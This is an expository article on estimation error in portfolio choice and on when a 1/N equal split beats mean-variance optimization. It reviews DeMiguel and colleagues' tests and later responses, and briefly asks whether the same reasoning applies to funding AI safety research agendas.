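# Estimation error and equal weighting: when a 1/N split beats an optimized allocation, and whether this applies to AI safety agendas

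## Equal weights, optimized weights and estimation error

Someone dividing a fixed budget among N options can estimate what each will return and calculate the best split from those estimates (an optimized allocation), or skip the estimates and give each option an equal share, 1/N. If the estimates were exactly right, the optimized allocation would do at least as well as the equal split, because an equal split is one of the divisions considered. But estimates are always somewhat wrong, and the loss from this estimation error can exceed the gain from optimizing. The best-known evidence comes from finance, where *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested fourteen methods of portfolio choice on seven sets of returns and found none consistently better than 1/N. The same choice arises in retirement saving, forecasting, research funding and, more recently,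 AI safety.

*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), an earlier draft of the same paper, traces the advice to split evenly to Issac bar Aha, a rabbi of about the fourth century. He recommended keeping one third of one's wealth in land, one third in goods for trade and one third at hand. Harry Markowitz set out a mathematical theory of portfolio choice much later, in *Portfolio Selection* (1952). He split the investor's job into two stages. In the first, the investor uses observation and experience to form beliefs about how each security will perform. In the second, the investor uses those beliefs to choose a portfolio. Markowitz dealt only with the second stage and took the estimates as given, but nearly all the problems with the theory since then have come from the first stage.

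### The mean-variance formula

An asset's weight is the fraction of the portfolio invested in it, and the weights add up to 100%. An investor can give an asset a negative weight by selling it short, which means borrowing the asset and selling it. Putting the proceeds into another asset can raise that asset's weight above 100%.

The expected return of an asset is the average of its possible returns, each counted by its probability. Its variance is the average squared distance of the return from that expected value, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation, or volatility. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two returns move together. Multiplying it by the two volatilities gives the covariance. A portfolio's expected return is just the weighted average of its assets' expected returns, but its variance depends on the correlations as well. For two assets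 with weights w₁ and w₂, volatilities σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, it is

w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂.

The last term shrinks as ρ falls, which is why spreading money reduces risk. Markowitz rejected the rule of maximizing expected return alone because an investor who followed it would put everything into the one security with the highest anticipated return.

His replacement, mean-variance optimization, sets expected return against variance. Write μ for the list of expected returns above the risk-free rate (what a safe deposit or government bill pays), Σ for the table of variances and covariances, and γ for the investor's dislike of risk. The investor chooses the weights w that maximize

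w′μ − (γ/2) w′Σw,

and the solution is w = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹μ. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the weights are simply proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, the inverse of the covariance matrix times the expected returns, and γ drops out. High expected return raises an asset's weight. The inverse matrix marks the asset down for its own risk and for duplicating what other assets already provide. If every asset has the same expected return, the same volatility and the same correlation with every other, the formula gives 1/N.

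These weights also give the highest possible Sharpe ratio, the usual measure for comparing portfolios. The ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. A portfolio that averages 8% a year above the risk-free rate with a standard deviation of 20% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4.

Nobody knows the true μ and Σ. The obvious approach, called the plug-in rule, is to compute means, variances and covariances from past returns and put them into the formula as if they were the true values. For 50 assets, that means estimating 50 means and 1,275 variances and covariances.

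The plug-in portfolio has the best Sharpe ratio by construction when it is evaluated on the same returns used for the estimates. Only out-of-sample returns show what an investor would have earned. DeMiguel and colleagues compute these with a rolling window. They estimate from 120 months of data, hold the resulting portfolio for the following month, then drop the oldest month, add the newest and repeat. They test the 1/N rule over the same months, but it requires no estimates.

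### What a one-point mistake does

DeMiguel and colleagues give a two-asset example that shows how badly the formula can perform. Both assets have a true expected return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. They are practically the same asset, and the best split is 50/50. The investor, however, estimates the first asset's return at 9% and gets everything else right.

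With equal volatilities, each asset's weight is proportional to its own expected return minus ρ times the other's. This is 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 for the first asset and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91 for the second. Dividing each by their sum, 0.17, gives weights of 635% and −535%. The formula produces such a large bet because the assets move almost in step, so buying the first and shorting the second appears to be a nearly riskless way to collect the extra point of return, even though that extra point does not exist.

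Both assets actually return 8%, so the portfolio does too, whatever the weights. But its volatility rises from just under 20% with an equal split to about 26% with the optimized weights. If the 8% is a return above the risk-free rate, the estimates implied a Sharpe ratio of 0.55, but the investor gets 0.31, and an equal split would have given 0.40. Much of the loss comes from the near-perfect correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, the same mistake would have moved the split only to about 55/45. DeMiguel and colleagues report that the weights they got from real data were much more extreme than those in this example.

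Optimizing favors options whose returns are overestimated, so errors in the inputs matter more than they would if they fell evenly in both directions. Mark Broadie's *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters* explains this with two securities that both truly return 1% a month but are estimated to return 1.4% and 0.4%. For someone who holds half of each, the errors mostly cancel, and the portfolio's estimated return of 0.9% is off by only 0.1 percentage points. Someone who picks the security with the higher estimate expects 1.4% and is off by 0.4 points. On average, the option with the highest estimate is overestimated, and the overestimate grows with the number of options.

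Estimation error can make an optimized portfolio worse than an equal split even without short selling. Broadie simulated 24 months of returns for five securities with known true means, from 0.6% to 2.2% a month, and allowed no short sales. The third security had a true mean of 1.4% but averaged 4.2% in the simulated data, so an investor maximizing estimated return alone would have put everything into it. An equal split across the five has the same true mean of 1.4% a month, but its volatility is about 6.0%, compared with 9.5% for the single security. This was one draw from a simulation, though Broadie's repeated trials showed that it was fairly typical.

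The same mechanism makes forecasts for an optimized portfolio too optimistic. In one of Broadie's cases, with four years of data and estimates of mean returns already corrected halfway towards their true values, a portfolio with an estimated return of 25% a year had a true expected return of about 20%.

### Why expected returns are the weak point

The error in the two-asset example was in a mean, and most estimation error comes from means. In *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, Merton (1980) showed that past returns give much more accurate estimates of variances and covariances than of expected returns. Even if the expected return never changed, he wrote, estimating it accurately would take a very long history of returns.

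The average growth rate over a period depends only on the starting and ending prices, so recording prices daily instead of monthly doesn't improve the estimate, and only more years of data help. Daily data do make estimates of volatility much more accurate, because each additional price change gives more evidence of how large the fluctuations are.

With T years of data, the typical error in an estimated mean (its standard error) is the annual volatility divided by the square root of T. At a volatility of 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points after 25 years, and reducing it to one point takes 400 years of data. The difference between the means of two closely matched assets can be estimated more precisely because their common movements cancel. But for the pair in the example, the standard error of that difference is still about 0.9 points after ten years, so a one-point error is ordinary.

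Broadie compares the difficulty of estimating means and volatilities by how much data an investor needs. Take two securities with expected returns of 1.5% and 1.0% a month, each with a monthly volatility of 7%, and a correlation of 0.5. To have a 90% chance of identifying the one with the higher expected return, the investor needs (1.28 × 0.07 / 0.005)² ≈ 321 months of data, or more than 26 years. Telling a volatility of 7% from one of 6% with the same confidence takes less than five years. Using a longer history also has a drawback, because returns from decades ago may come from a market that no longer exists.

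Once in the formula, errors in means also do more harm than errors in covariances. Chopra and Ziemba estimated in 1993 that they matter about twenty times as much, a figure that *Portfolio Optimization with Estimation Errors* (2024) still cites. In Broadie's simulations, with four years of data and moderate risk aversion, the average return of the chosen portfolio typically missed its target by 0.48 points a month. Halving the errors in the means cut the miss to 0.28, while halving the errors in either the volatilities or the correlations cut it only to 0.47. An investor who wants the least possible risk, whatever the return, doesn't need the means at all.

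Estimating covariances can still be a problem when there are many of them. Fonseca (2026), in *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio*, notes that once the number of assets is comparable to the number of observations, the estimated covariance matrix becomes ill-conditioned, so inverting it turns small errors into large ones.

### The case against optimizers, and a compromise

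Researchers noticed early that estimation error could favour equal weights. Bloomfield, Leftwich and Long found in 1977 that plug-in portfolios did not outperform an equally weighted one. Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz meets Talmud*, quote Jobson and Korkie as saying in 1980 that equal weighting "can outperform the Markowitz rule" because of estimation error. Michaud (1989) wrote in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* that the major problem with mean-variance optimization is that it tends to maximize the effects of errors in its inputs. His *Efficient Asset Management* (1998) describes this as "a molehill of garbage in, a mountain of garbage out." Michaud also wrote in 1989 that without constraints, mean-variance optimization can do worse than equal weighting.

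Michaud has a stake in the matter, since he runs an investment firm and has advocated a rival method. In his *Comment on* an article by Kritzman, Michaud (2019) reports that Kritzman dismissed "error maximization" as hype in 2006, based on two worked portfolios.

The two-asset example lends the dismissal some support. If short sales are forbidden, the investor who believes the 9% figure puts everything into the first asset. The correct split is 50/50, but the mistake barely changes the true Sharpe ratio because the two assets are nearly identical. Broadie's five securities really differed, so backing the wrong one was expensive. Extreme weights alone therefore do not prove that an optimizer has done harm, since the harm depends on what the misplaced money would have earned elsewhere.

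Michaud still thought optimizing was better than many ad hoc methods at combining a client's aims and constraints, and he held that the calculation should include any reliable information. The disagreement is mostly over how much of the information is reliable.

Shrinkage uses estimates without fully trusting them, by pulling each one part of the way towards a common value, and further when the estimates are noisier. In the form that DeMiguel and colleagues describe, which goes back to the statistician Charles Stein in the 1950s, the shrunken mean is (1 − φ) times the estimated mean plus φ times a grand mean, with φ between 0 and 1. In the two-asset example, with a grand mean of 8.5% and φ = ½, the estimates of 9% and 8% become 8.75% and 8.25%, and the weights fall from 635% and −535% to 343% and −243%, which are still extreme. As φ approaches 1, the weights approach 50/50, so equal weighting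 is the extreme case of shrinkage. An investor can also shrink the weights themselves by mixing an optimized portfolio with an equal one in any proportion. Tu and Zhou describe this as trading bias against variance. The 1/N rule is biased because it is almost never exactly the best division, but it has no variance because it ignores the data.

Does the reasoning that favours equal weights in a portfolio also favour an even split of funding across AI safety agendas? An agenda is a line of research with its own problem and method, such as interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) or testing for dangerous capabilities. Agendas have no record of monthly returns, so estimates of their payoffs are presumably much noisier than those in the examples above, which seems to favour an even split. But agendas may also differ in value by far more than two stocks do, in which case an even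 split gives up more.

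## The 2009 test of fourteen portfolio models against equal weighting

The examples so far show that estimation error can ruin an optimized portfolio, but not how often it does so with real returns. To measure this, DeMiguel and colleagues applied fourteen optimizing models and the 1/N rule to the same decades of monthly data and compared what an investor following each would have earned. The detailed figures here come from their June 2006 draft. The abstract published in 2009 gives the same main findings.

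### Models, data and measures

One of the fourteen models is the plug-in rule. The other thirteen try to limit the damage from estimation error.

Three of the models are Bayesian, which means they combine the data with a prior belief. The first starts with no particular belief. With ten years of data, it produces practically the same portfolio as the plug-in approach, so DeMiguel and colleagues leave it out of their tables. The Bayes-Stein model shrinks the estimated means towards a common value. The Data-and-Model approach shrinks them towards the predictions of a standard theory of asset prices, by an amount that depends on how far the investor trusts that theory. The main tests assume 50% confidence in the theory.

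Another three models restrict the estimates. The minimum-variance portfolio uses the covariances but not the means. The market portfolio holds assets in proportion to their total market value, so it needs no estimates. A model by MacKinlay and Pástor estimates means and covariances together, on the assumption that the same hidden factors drive both.

Four models prohibit short sales. Three are the plug-in, Bayes-Stein and minimum-variance portfolios with that constraint added, and the fourth is a minimum-variance portfolio in which every asset gets at least half of its 1/N share. The last three models are mixtures. Kan and Zhou's "three-fund" model combines the plug-in and minimum-variance portfolios, and another model combines minimum variance with 1/N. The third, a "robust" portfolio for investors who dislike uncertainty about the estimates, also falls between plug-in and minimum variance,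 so the authors don't report it separately.

The seven datasets consist mostly of returns on groups of stocks rather than single companies. One covers ten sectors of the S&P 500 from 1981 to 2002, another covers ten US industries from 1963 to 2004, and a third covers the stock indexes of eight countries from 1970 to 2001. Each of these three also includes a broad market index as an extra asset. A fourth has only three assets: the US market, a portfolio that buys small companies and shorts large ones, and a portfolio that buys companies with a high book value relative to their price and shorts those with a low one. The remaining three all use the same twenty portfolios of US stocks, grouped by size and book value, and differ only in which broad portfolios are added, so the seven datasets provide fewer than seven independent tests. Two of the seven gave nearly identical results, so the tables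 cover six.

DeMiguel and colleagues estimated each model on a rolling window of 120 months, then again with 60. Besides the Sharpe ratio, they measured certainty-equivalent return and turnover. The certainty-equivalent return is the riskless return that an investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio. It equals the average return minus γ/2 times the variance, which is the quantity that mean-variance optimization maximizes. The main tables use a γ of 1, which implies an investor who is quite tolerant of risk: a monthly volatility of 5% lowers the certainty-equivalent return by only 0.125 percentage points. Turnover is the share of wealth that the investor trades each month. Even 1/N requires some trading, because price changes push the weights away from equality.

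### Results out of sample

These are the monthly Sharpe ratios for 1/N, the plug-in rule and three of the other models. The number of assets is in brackets.

| | S&P sectors (11) | US industries (11) | International (9) | Three broad portfolios (3) | Size and book value, one added (21) | Size and book value, four added (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/N | 0.1876 | 0.1353 | 0.1277 | 0.2240 | 0.1623 | 0.1753 |
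| Plug-in, in sample | 0.3848 | 0.2124 | 0.2090 | 0.2851 | 0.5098 | 0.5364 |
| Plug-in, out of sample | 0.0794 | −0.0363 | −0.0719 | 0.2186 | −0.0684 | −0.0031 |
| Bayes-Stein | 0.0811 | −0.0319 | −0.0528 | 0.2536 | −0.0636 | −0.0042 |
| Minimum variance | 0.0820 | 0.1554 | 0.1490 | 0.2493 | 0.2778 | −0.0183 |
| Minimum variance, no short sales | 0.0834 | 0.1425 | 0.1501 | 0.2493 | 0.1546 | 0.3580 |

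For the S&P sectors, the best portfolio in hindsight had a Sharpe ratio of 0.3848, about twice the 0.1876 of the equal split. An investor who had to estimate the weights in advance got 0.0794. In the international data, the ratio fell from 0.2090 in hindsight to −0.0719 with estimated weights, so the portfolio earned less on average than the risk-free rate. The plug-in rule did worse than 1/N in all six datasets. The hindsight figures overstate the achievable gain, because weights chosen in hindsight also benefit from luck.

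The estimated weights were extreme. Even in hindsight, the best international portfolio held −505% in the World index and 290% in US stocks. In the rolling test, the weight on the World index ranged from −80,009% to +256,461%, though elsewhere the draft gives this range as −148,195% to +116,828%. In the industry data, weights ranged from about −3.8 million percent to +970,000%.

Part of this comes from the design of the test. The World index is close to a weighted sum of the country indexes, so the dataset contains a near-duplicate, like the pair of assets with a correlation of 0.99. Rescaling the weights to sum to 100% adds to the problem. If the long and short positions in the raw solution nearly cancel, dividing by their near-zero sum inflates every position. If that sum is slightly negative, the division also turns purchases into short sales.

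The Bayesian models, which are designed to deal with estimation error, hardly helped. Bayes-Stein beat 1/N only in the three-asset dataset, and not by a statistically significant margin. It pulled the estimated means 31% to 66% of the way towards a common value, depending on the dataset, but its weights were still closer to the plug-in weights than to the correct ones. The Data-and-Model approach had a lower Sharpe ratio than 1/N in every dataset. Forbidding short sales prevented the plug-in rule's worst results, but it still trailed 1/N in four of the six datasets.

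Ignoring the estimated mean returns helped more than correcting them. The minimum-variance portfolio, which ignores them, beat 1/N in four of the six datasets, though the difference was statistically significant in only one. Its Sharpe ratio on the twenty size and book-value portfolios was 0.2778 with one broad portfolio added, but −0.0183 with four added. Forbidding short sales raised the second figure to 0.3580, twice that of 1/N. DeMiguel and colleagues cite Jagannathan and Ma's explanation that such a ban has much the same effect as shrinking the extreme entries of the covariance matrix. The most successful models therefore ignored the estimated means and limited their reliance on the estimated covariances.

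According to the draft's introduction, minimum variance without short sales never beats 1/N by a statistically significant margin, but the draft's own table marks the difference between their Sharpe ratios of 0.3580 and 0.1753 as significant. In that dataset, the minimum-variance portfolio had a lower certainty-equivalent return than 1/N, 0.51% a month against 0.72%. The two measures imply that it earned roughly 0.5% a month with a volatility of 1.5%, while 1/N earned about 0.8% with a volatility of 4.8%. An investor who cares little about risk would prefer 1/N, unless they could borrow cheaply to enlarge the minimum-variance portfolio.

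DeMiguel and colleagues also rank the strategies by summing their ranks across datasets. On the Sharpe ratio, 1/N comes fifth, behind, in order, the hindsight portfolio (first by construction), minimum variance with a floor under each weight, the mixture of minimum variance and 1/N, and minimum variance without short sales. On certainty-equivalent return, 1/N comes second, behind the hindsight portfolio, but it falls to fourth when the investor's risk aversion, γ, is 3 and to seventh when γ is 5.

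1/N also keeps trading costs low, since it required trading only 1.6% to 3.1% of wealth a month. The plug-in rule required 39 times as much trading in the S&P sector dataset and about 600,000 times as much in the industry dataset. Minimum variance without short sales required 1.1 to 3.9 times as much as 1/N. Only the market portfolio, which needs no trading, was clearly cheaper, and it had a lower Sharpe ratio than 1/N in every dataset.

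The findings stayed much the same when the test used 60 months of data instead of 120, kept old months instead of dropping them, or held each portfolio for a year. Removing the broad portfolios, which nearly duplicated other assets on the list, moved 1/N from fifth to sixth on the Sharpe ratio and from second to fourth on certainty-equivalent return. Letting the investor hold a risk-free asset, so that the risky weights no longer had to add up to 100%, left 1/N fifth on the Sharpe ratio but dropped it to ninth on certainty-equivalent return, though even then no model consistently beat it.

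"None is consistently better" is a weaker claim than "1/N is better", and the data often can't show which strategy is better. The S&P data leave 144 months for testing after the first 120. A monthly Sharpe ratio measured over 144 months has a standard error of about 0.08, so even the gap between 0.1876 and 0.0794 is not significant by the usual standards (P = 0.12). The evidence that 1/N beats the plug-in rule is solid in four of the six datasets. The minimum-variance models perform closer to 1/N, and a test this imprecise could easily miss a real advantage for one of them.

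Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the test with data extended to 2023, a period that includes the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, and deducted trading costs of half a percent. They again found no strategy that significantly beat 1/N in every dataset, although more strategies did so in at least one, which they attribute to higher volatility. The strategies that did best also changed. With the twenty size and book-value portfolios and four broad ones, the plug-in rule now had a Sharpe ratio of 0.4215, against 0.1942 for 1/N. Minimum variance without short sales, which had stood out in the original test, had a ratio of only 0.1428, so an investor who relied on the earlier results would have chosen the wrong model.

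### How many months of data would be enough

The historical data cover a few decades, so they can't show how long an investor would have to wait before optimizing outperformed equal weighting. DeMiguel and colleagues work this out mathematically for the plug-in rule, building on an approach by Kan and Zhou.

Take any fixed mix of risky assets, with an average return m above the risk-free rate and a variance v. The investor puts an amount a into the mix and leaves the rest in the risk-free asset, for a payoff of

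am − (γ/2)a²v.

The best amount is a = m/(γv), which gives a payoff of m²/(2γv). Since m²/v is the square of the mix's Sharpe ratio S, the payoff is S²/(2γ). Write S\* for the true Sharpe ratio of the optimal mix and S_ew for that of the equal one. An investor who splits evenly then loses

(S\*² − S_ew²)/(2γ)

compared with one who knows everything.

An investor who knows the covariances but estimates the means from M months of data gets the weights wrong by (1/γ)Σ⁻¹e, where e is the vector of errors in the estimated means. Because the payoff is quadratic and peaks at the true optimum, the loss is e′Σ⁻¹e/(2γ). Averaging over M independent months divides the variance by M, so the errors have covariance Σ/M. Then e′Σ⁻¹e is a sum of N squared errors, one for each asset, that average 1/M each. The expected loss is therefore N/(2γM).

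The 1/N rule has the smaller expected loss when

S\*² − S_ew² < N/M.

The left side is what the investor would gain by weighting the assets unequally if the right weights were known, and the right side is what the investor loses by having to estimate them. Each extra asset adds another mean to estimate, while each extra month of data improves the estimates. The investor's risk aversion cancels out.

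DeMiguel and colleagues use monthly Sharpe ratios of S\* = 0.15 and S_ew = 0.12 for the US stock market, so the left side is 0.0225 − 0.0144 = 0.0081. With 25 assets, optimizing beats equal weighting only when 25/M is below 0.0081, so M has to exceed 25/0.0081 ≈ 3,086 months, or 257 years. With 50 assets and the same Sharpe ratios, M has to exceed 6,173 months.

With the usual 120 months of data, the plug-in rule does worse than this comparison suggests. For 25 assets, N/M is 0.208, about nine times the 0.0225 that perfect knowledge would be worth. The investor would expect to do better by holding only the risk-free asset, and would need about 1,111 months of data for the rule to match it.

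The comparison also favors 1/N by assuming that the investor who splits evenly knows the right total amount to hold in risky assets, while the plug-in investor must estimate that from the data too. This assumption is meant to separate the choice among assets from the choice of how much to invest. If the plug-in investor also gets this help and may scale the whole portfolio down by the best constant factor, the 3,086 months fall to about 1,975, which is still 165 years.

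When the covariances are unknown as well, the condition for 1/N to win becomes

kS\*² − S_ew² < h,

with

k = [M/(M − N − 2)] × [2 − M(M − 2)/((M − N − 1)(M − N − 4))]

and

h = NM(M − 2)/[(M − N − 1)(M − N − 2)(M − N − 4)].

The factor k is below 1, so it reduces the value of optimizing, and h is a little larger than N/M. In the example with 25 assets, having to estimate the covariances as well as the means raises the required history from 3,086 to about 3,239 months, or only 5%. If the means were known and only the covariances had to be estimated, about 150 months would be enough. Nearly all of the required history is therefore needed to estimate the means, as Merton's work on expected returns suggests.

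The 2009 abstract rounds the figures to about 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50. Based on simulations, it also applies them to the models that extend the plug-in rule. Yuan and Zhou (2022), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, accept that the theory is unreliable in practice because it needs such long samples. Later theoretical work examines why this happens.

The figure of 3,000 months depends on how much better the optimal portfolio is than equal weighting. The assumed S\* of 0.15 is roughly the Sharpe ratio of the market as a whole, so using it assumes that even perfect knowledge would do little better than holding the market. If S_ew is 0.08 instead of 0.12, the requirement for 25 assets drops to a little over 1,600 months. With S\* = 0.40 and S_ew = 0.20, close to the S&P sector figures, the full condition gives about 320 months, or 27 years. That is still more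 than the ten years of data in the test, but an investor might have that much.

### Simulations with known true values

The formula covers only the plug-in rule. To study the other models, DeMiguel and colleagues simulated 2,000 years of monthly returns from a market whose true means and covariances they had set. A single market factor, with an average return of 8% a year above the risk-free rate and a volatility of 16%, affects all the assets. Each asset also has its own random movements, with an average volatility of 20% a year. Returns follow a normal distribution that never changes. These conditions should suit the optimizing models, since most of them make these assumptions.

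With 25 assets, the true optimal portfolio has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.1477. The plug-in rule had a ratio of 0.0007 with ten years of data and −0.0084 with thirty. With 500 years it reached 0.1353, still below 1/N's 0.1447. With ten assets, 500 years of data was enough for it to beat 1/N, 0.1416 to 0.1356. No model did noticeably better than 1/N with ten or thirty years of data, whatever the number of assets.

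But optimizing could barely improve on 1/N in this market. With 25 assets, the Sharpe ratio of 1/N was only 0.003 below the best possible. The formula gives a required history of 29,227 months for that case and 158,043 months for 50 assets. The small possible gain accounts for these long histories as much as the noise in the estimates does.

DeMiguel and colleagues therefore built a second market that is harder for 1/N by raising the assets' own volatility from 20% to 75%, far above what they observe in US stocks. The best possible Sharpe ratio stays at 0.1477, but with ten assets, 1/N's ratio falls from 0.1356 to 0.0842. The plug-in rule still reached only 0.0063 with ten years of data and needed thirty years to roughly match 1/N, at 0.0857, but minimum variance without short sales reached 0.1404 with ten years. It also beat 1/N with 25 assets, by 0.1327 to 0.1139, and fell slightly behind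 with 50, at 0.1211 against 0.1269.

So when an equal split is clearly wrong, a model that ignores mean returns can beat it with an ordinary amount of data. The simulated market makes this easy because the market factor is one of the assets, has no asset-specific risk, and is also the optimal portfolio. A rule that only minimizes risk puts most of the money into that asset and ends up near the optimum without using estimates of expected returns. The same rule would do much less well in a market where the safest assets were also poor investments.

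### The authors' conclusions

DeMiguel and colleagues use 1/N as a benchmark and write that their purpose is "not to advocate the use of the 1/N heuristic." Since the rule is simple and costs almost nothing to follow, anyone proposing a more elaborate method should first show that it does better.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal say optimizing should beat 1/N when the data history is long, the true optimal portfolio has a much higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N, and there are few assets. With fewer assets, there are fewer quantities to estimate, and an equal split spreads risk less effectively. The results for the three-asset dataset fit this explanation. The plug-in rule had a Sharpe ratio of 0.2186, close to 0.2240 for 1/N, and a slightly higher certainty-equivalent return, though neither difference was significant.

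For future work, they advise putting more effort into estimating expected returns and using more information than past averages. The models in the main test had little information beyond those averages. In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins has some sympathy with the objection that a short run of past returns is a poor basis for estimating expected returns.

The draft includes one method that uses other information, developed by Brandt, Santa-Clara and Valkanov. It starts from the market portfolio and tilts the weights according to company characteristics such as size or recent performance. The investor estimates one coefficient for each characteristic and applies it to every asset, so adding assets doesn't add coefficients. With ten industries, the method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.181 against 0.139 for 1/N, a difference that could be chance. With 100 portfolios grouped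 by size and book value, it had 0.364 against 0.122, a statistically significant difference. Having many assets hurts the plug-in rule but helped here, because each asset adds evidence about the same few coefficients.

Those ratios don't account for trading costs, and with 100 portfolios the method's turnover was 143 times that of 1/N. If 1/N trades about 2% of wealth a month there, as it does in the main datasets, the method would trade nearly three times the portfolio's value every month. At the half-percent trading cost that Gelmini and Uberti use, this would take about 1.4% of the investor's wealth each month.

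## Later attempts to beat equal weighting

DeMiguel and colleagues gave their optimizers the average returns of the past five or ten years, and many replies begin with that choice. *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) argues that such averages often produce forecasts no sensible investor would believe. Collins recounts the paper's example from February 2009, during the financial crisis, when the trailing 60-month return was −5.66% for the S&P 500 and about 3% for a major bond index. An optimizer that takes these figures as expected returns will avoid stocks or sell them short. But if investors had really expected stocks to lose money while safer bonds paid 3%, nobody would have wanted to hold stocks.

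### Better assumptions about returns

Kritzman, Page and Turkington, who call 1/N "a capitulation to cynicism," tried three alternatives to the short averages. The first was the minimum-variance portfolio, which needs no return estimates. The second used a constant risk premium for each asset, estimated from a long history that ended before the test began. The third was an average over a sample that grew as new data arrived. They built more than 50,000 optimized portfolios from 13 datasets containing 1,028 return series and compared them with 1/N and the market portfolio. The optimized portfolios usually did better out of sample.

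But short averages can't be the whole explanation. The 2009 findings barely changed with a growing sample, and DeMiguel and colleagues had already tried minimum variance. The new element is the long-run premium. It helps most when the assets differ in kind, as stocks and bonds do, because decades of data and economic reasoning both suggest that stocks should earn more. Ten industries in the same stock market are much harder to rank this way.

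Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) restated the case in September, after the *Financial Analysts Journal* named their article among the 23 most influential in its 80 years. They again blame five-year extrapolations and report no new test. They also say that equal weighting implies all information about returns, risks and correlations is worthless. That goes too far, since an investor can think the information has some value but is too noisy to act on. Kritzman and Turkington work for State Street Associates, part of a large financial firm, so they also have a professional interest in optimization.

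### Rules that ignore correlations

Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, criticize the design of the 2009 test for a different reason, arguing that it concentrated on portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme turnover. In their own tests, mean-variance optimization often beat 1/N before trading costs, but those costs could erase the advantage. They therefore designed two kinds of rules that require very little trading.

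The simpler kind, volatility timing, gives asset i the weight

wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²)^η / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²)^η,

where σᵢ is its estimated volatility and η sets how strongly the investor reacts to differences in volatility. At η = 0 the rule is 1/N. With two assets whose volatilities are 10% and 20%, η = 1 gives a split of 80/20, η = 2 gives 94/6, and η = 4 puts almost everything into the safer one.

Reward-to-risk timing multiplies 1/σᵢ² by the asset's estimated return above the risk-free rate, counting negative estimates as zero. A variant replaces the estimated return with the asset's average beta, which measures how strongly the asset moves with a few broad market factors. None of these rules uses correlations or allows short sales, so none can buy one of two near-duplicate assets and short the other. In the earlier two-asset example, where the plug-in rule gave weights of 635% and −535%, reward-to-risk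 timing with η = 1 gives 53% and 47%.

In *It's All in the Timing*, Kirby and Ostdiek report that these rules outperform 1/N even with high trading costs, but they used only four datasets.

In *Can Volatility Solve the Naive Portfolio Puzzle?*, Curran and Zalla (2021) used only variances and covariances in most of their tests, but estimated them with more elaborate methods. They applied fourteen statistical models of volatility to six datasets of at most eleven assets each, using ten-year rolling windows. Some models give recent months more weight, and others allow volatility to rise and fall over time. They used each model to build minimum-variance portfolios (with and without short sales), a volatility-timing portfolio, and a portfolio that also uses average returns. Averaged over all the tests, the Sharpe ratio was 30% higher than 1/N's and the volatility was 9% lower. The portfolio that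 used average returns did comparatively badly, which Curran and Zalla attribute to error in those averages.

Most of 1/N's wins came from one dataset of three broad US portfolios. Without that dataset, twelve of the fourteen models would not have done significantly worse than 1/N on any measure. This helps show where the methods fail, but an investor could not have known in advance which dataset to leave out.

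### How much forecasting skill is enough

*In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation: What If We Can Forecast?* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) considers investors who know something that past averages don't contain. It measures their skill by the information coefficient (IC), the correlation between forecasts and actual returns. Earlier studies put the IC between 0 and 0.1, so even a good forecaster's predictions explain at most 1% of the variation in returns.

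Allen and colleagues derive the skill at which optimizing and equal weighting give the same expected payoff, assuming that the investor knows the covariances. Their formula simplifies to

IC\*² = 1/M − G/(N − 1),

where M is the number of months of data, N the number of assets, and G the advantage of the best possible portfolio over 1/N, in the same units as the difference in squared Sharpe ratios used earlier. If the forecaster has no skill at all, optimizing wins when G exceeds (N − 1)/M, which is almost exactly the condition that DeMiguel and colleagues found.

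With their figures of G = 0.0081 and 25 assets, an investor needs an IC of about 0.09 with 120 months of data, which is at the top of the usual range, and about 0.04 with 497 months. Other things being equal, each extra asset adds IC² and subtracts 1/M, so a longer list of assets can help a skilled forecaster but hurts an unskilled one.

Allen and colleagues go further and claim that optimizing wins without any skill on all five of the 2009 datasets they had. They also put each dataset's actual length and observed Sharpe ratios into the 2009 condition, and find that it favors optimizing in all six cases. But the Sharpe ratios they use for optimizing come from portfolios chosen in hindsight. Errors in the estimated means raise the squared Sharpe ratio of a hindsight portfolio by about N/M on average, but raise that of the 1/N portfolio by only about 1/M. This overstates the gap between the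 two by about (N − 1)/M, which is nearly the entire gap the condition requires for optimizing to win.

For the US industries, the hindsight gap is 0.21² − 0.14² = 0.0245, just above the hurdle of 11/497 = 0.0221. Subtracting the 0.020 expected from luck leaves 0.004, which is below the hurdle, so 1/N beats the optimized allocation. The correction also reverses the result for the international data. In the other four datasets, the gap stays above the hurdle after the correction.

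Allen and colleagues have a better point about long lists of assets. DeMiguel and colleagues kept the Sharpe ratios fixed when they went from 25 assets to 50. Using US data from 1926 to 2013, Allen and colleagues divided the market into 5 industries and then into as many as 48. The average correlation between industries fell from 0.80 to 0.58, and the Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio in hindsight rose from 0.16 to 0.37, while that of 1/N barely moved. Luck explains only a small part of that rise. The investor has more to estimate when the market is divided more finely, but can also use more real differences between the assets.

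Allen and colleagues tested the effect of skill by simulating a fund manager with one analyst per stock. In each of 1,000 runs, the manager estimated everything from the last 60 months and then invested for 120 months. With almost no skill (an IC of 0.001), the optimized portfolio did worse than 1/N, and its Sharpe ratio fell as the number of stocks grew. With an IC of 0.07, which means getting the direction right 53.5% of the time, the optimized portfolio's monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.14 to 0.16 with 10 stocks, 0.32 to 0.39 with 100 and about 0.8 with 500. The ratio for 1/N stayed between 0.14 and 0.16.

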